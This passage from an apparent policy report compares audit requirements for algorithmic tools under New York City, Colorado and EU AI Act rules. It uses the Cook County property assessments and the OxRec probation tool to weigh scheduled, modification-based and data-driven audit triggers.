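Most rules on repeated audits require them on a fixed schedule or after the system changes. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 5, 2023, requires yearly audits of hiring tools. Colorado's 2024 law on AI required an assessment at deployment, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law that drops these assessments and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

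Article 43 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Providers carry out this assessment themselves for most public-sector uses. Article 72 requires them to collect performance data for as long as the system is in use, but Liu points out that it doesn't specify which results should prompt a review.

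The Act's original text applied most duties for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as benefits and probation until December 2027 at the latest. Public bodies have longer to comply for systems they already use. The Inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system and puts its deadline at August 2, 2030, although the duty to train staff in using AI already applies.

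Agencies have until 2030 to make an older system comply with the rules, unless its design changes significantly, in which case the rules apply sooner. This could discourage the repairs that OxRec needs, since retraining the tool on Dutch data might bring the deadline forward by several years.

Neither kind of rule would have worked well in Cook County. The southern suburbs' slope moved by nearly a fifth between 2017 and 2020, although the county changed neither the values nor the method behind them. A rule based on modifications would have missed this, and a yearly audit would have detected it only by comparing the frozen values with new sales. Yearly audits of the new system would also have reported a large gain in Chicago in 2021 and almost none in the suburbs over the next two years.

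Liu suggests using sales records to decide when to audit. The assessor can calculate the ratio of assessed value to sale price in cheap and expensive neighborhoods at any time, and could order a full audit when the ratios diverge. This would concentrate audits in periods of rapid change and save money in stable ones. Liu has not tested whether this works better than a yearly audit, and someone would still have to decide how large a divergence should trigger an audit.

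A trigger of this kind would not have caught OxRec's swapped formulas, because the fault was there from launch and nothing changed afterwards. A yearly audit like New York's would probably have missed it too, because it compares how often groups are selected and does not check whether the scores are right. The test that would have caught it should be run before launch and after every software update.

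Population triggers are also harder to build where outcomes arrive late or only for some people. A home's price is known as soon as it sells, but the probation service has to wait two years to learn whether someone reoffended, and a benefits agency learns the truth only about the claims it checks. Without waiting for outcomes, both could monitor who they score, for example the share of people with drug problems or the share who arrived in the country recently. For OxRec, such a comparison would have raised an alarm before the launch, since the developers already knew that the Dutch group differed from the Swedish prisoners in drug use and violent offenses.
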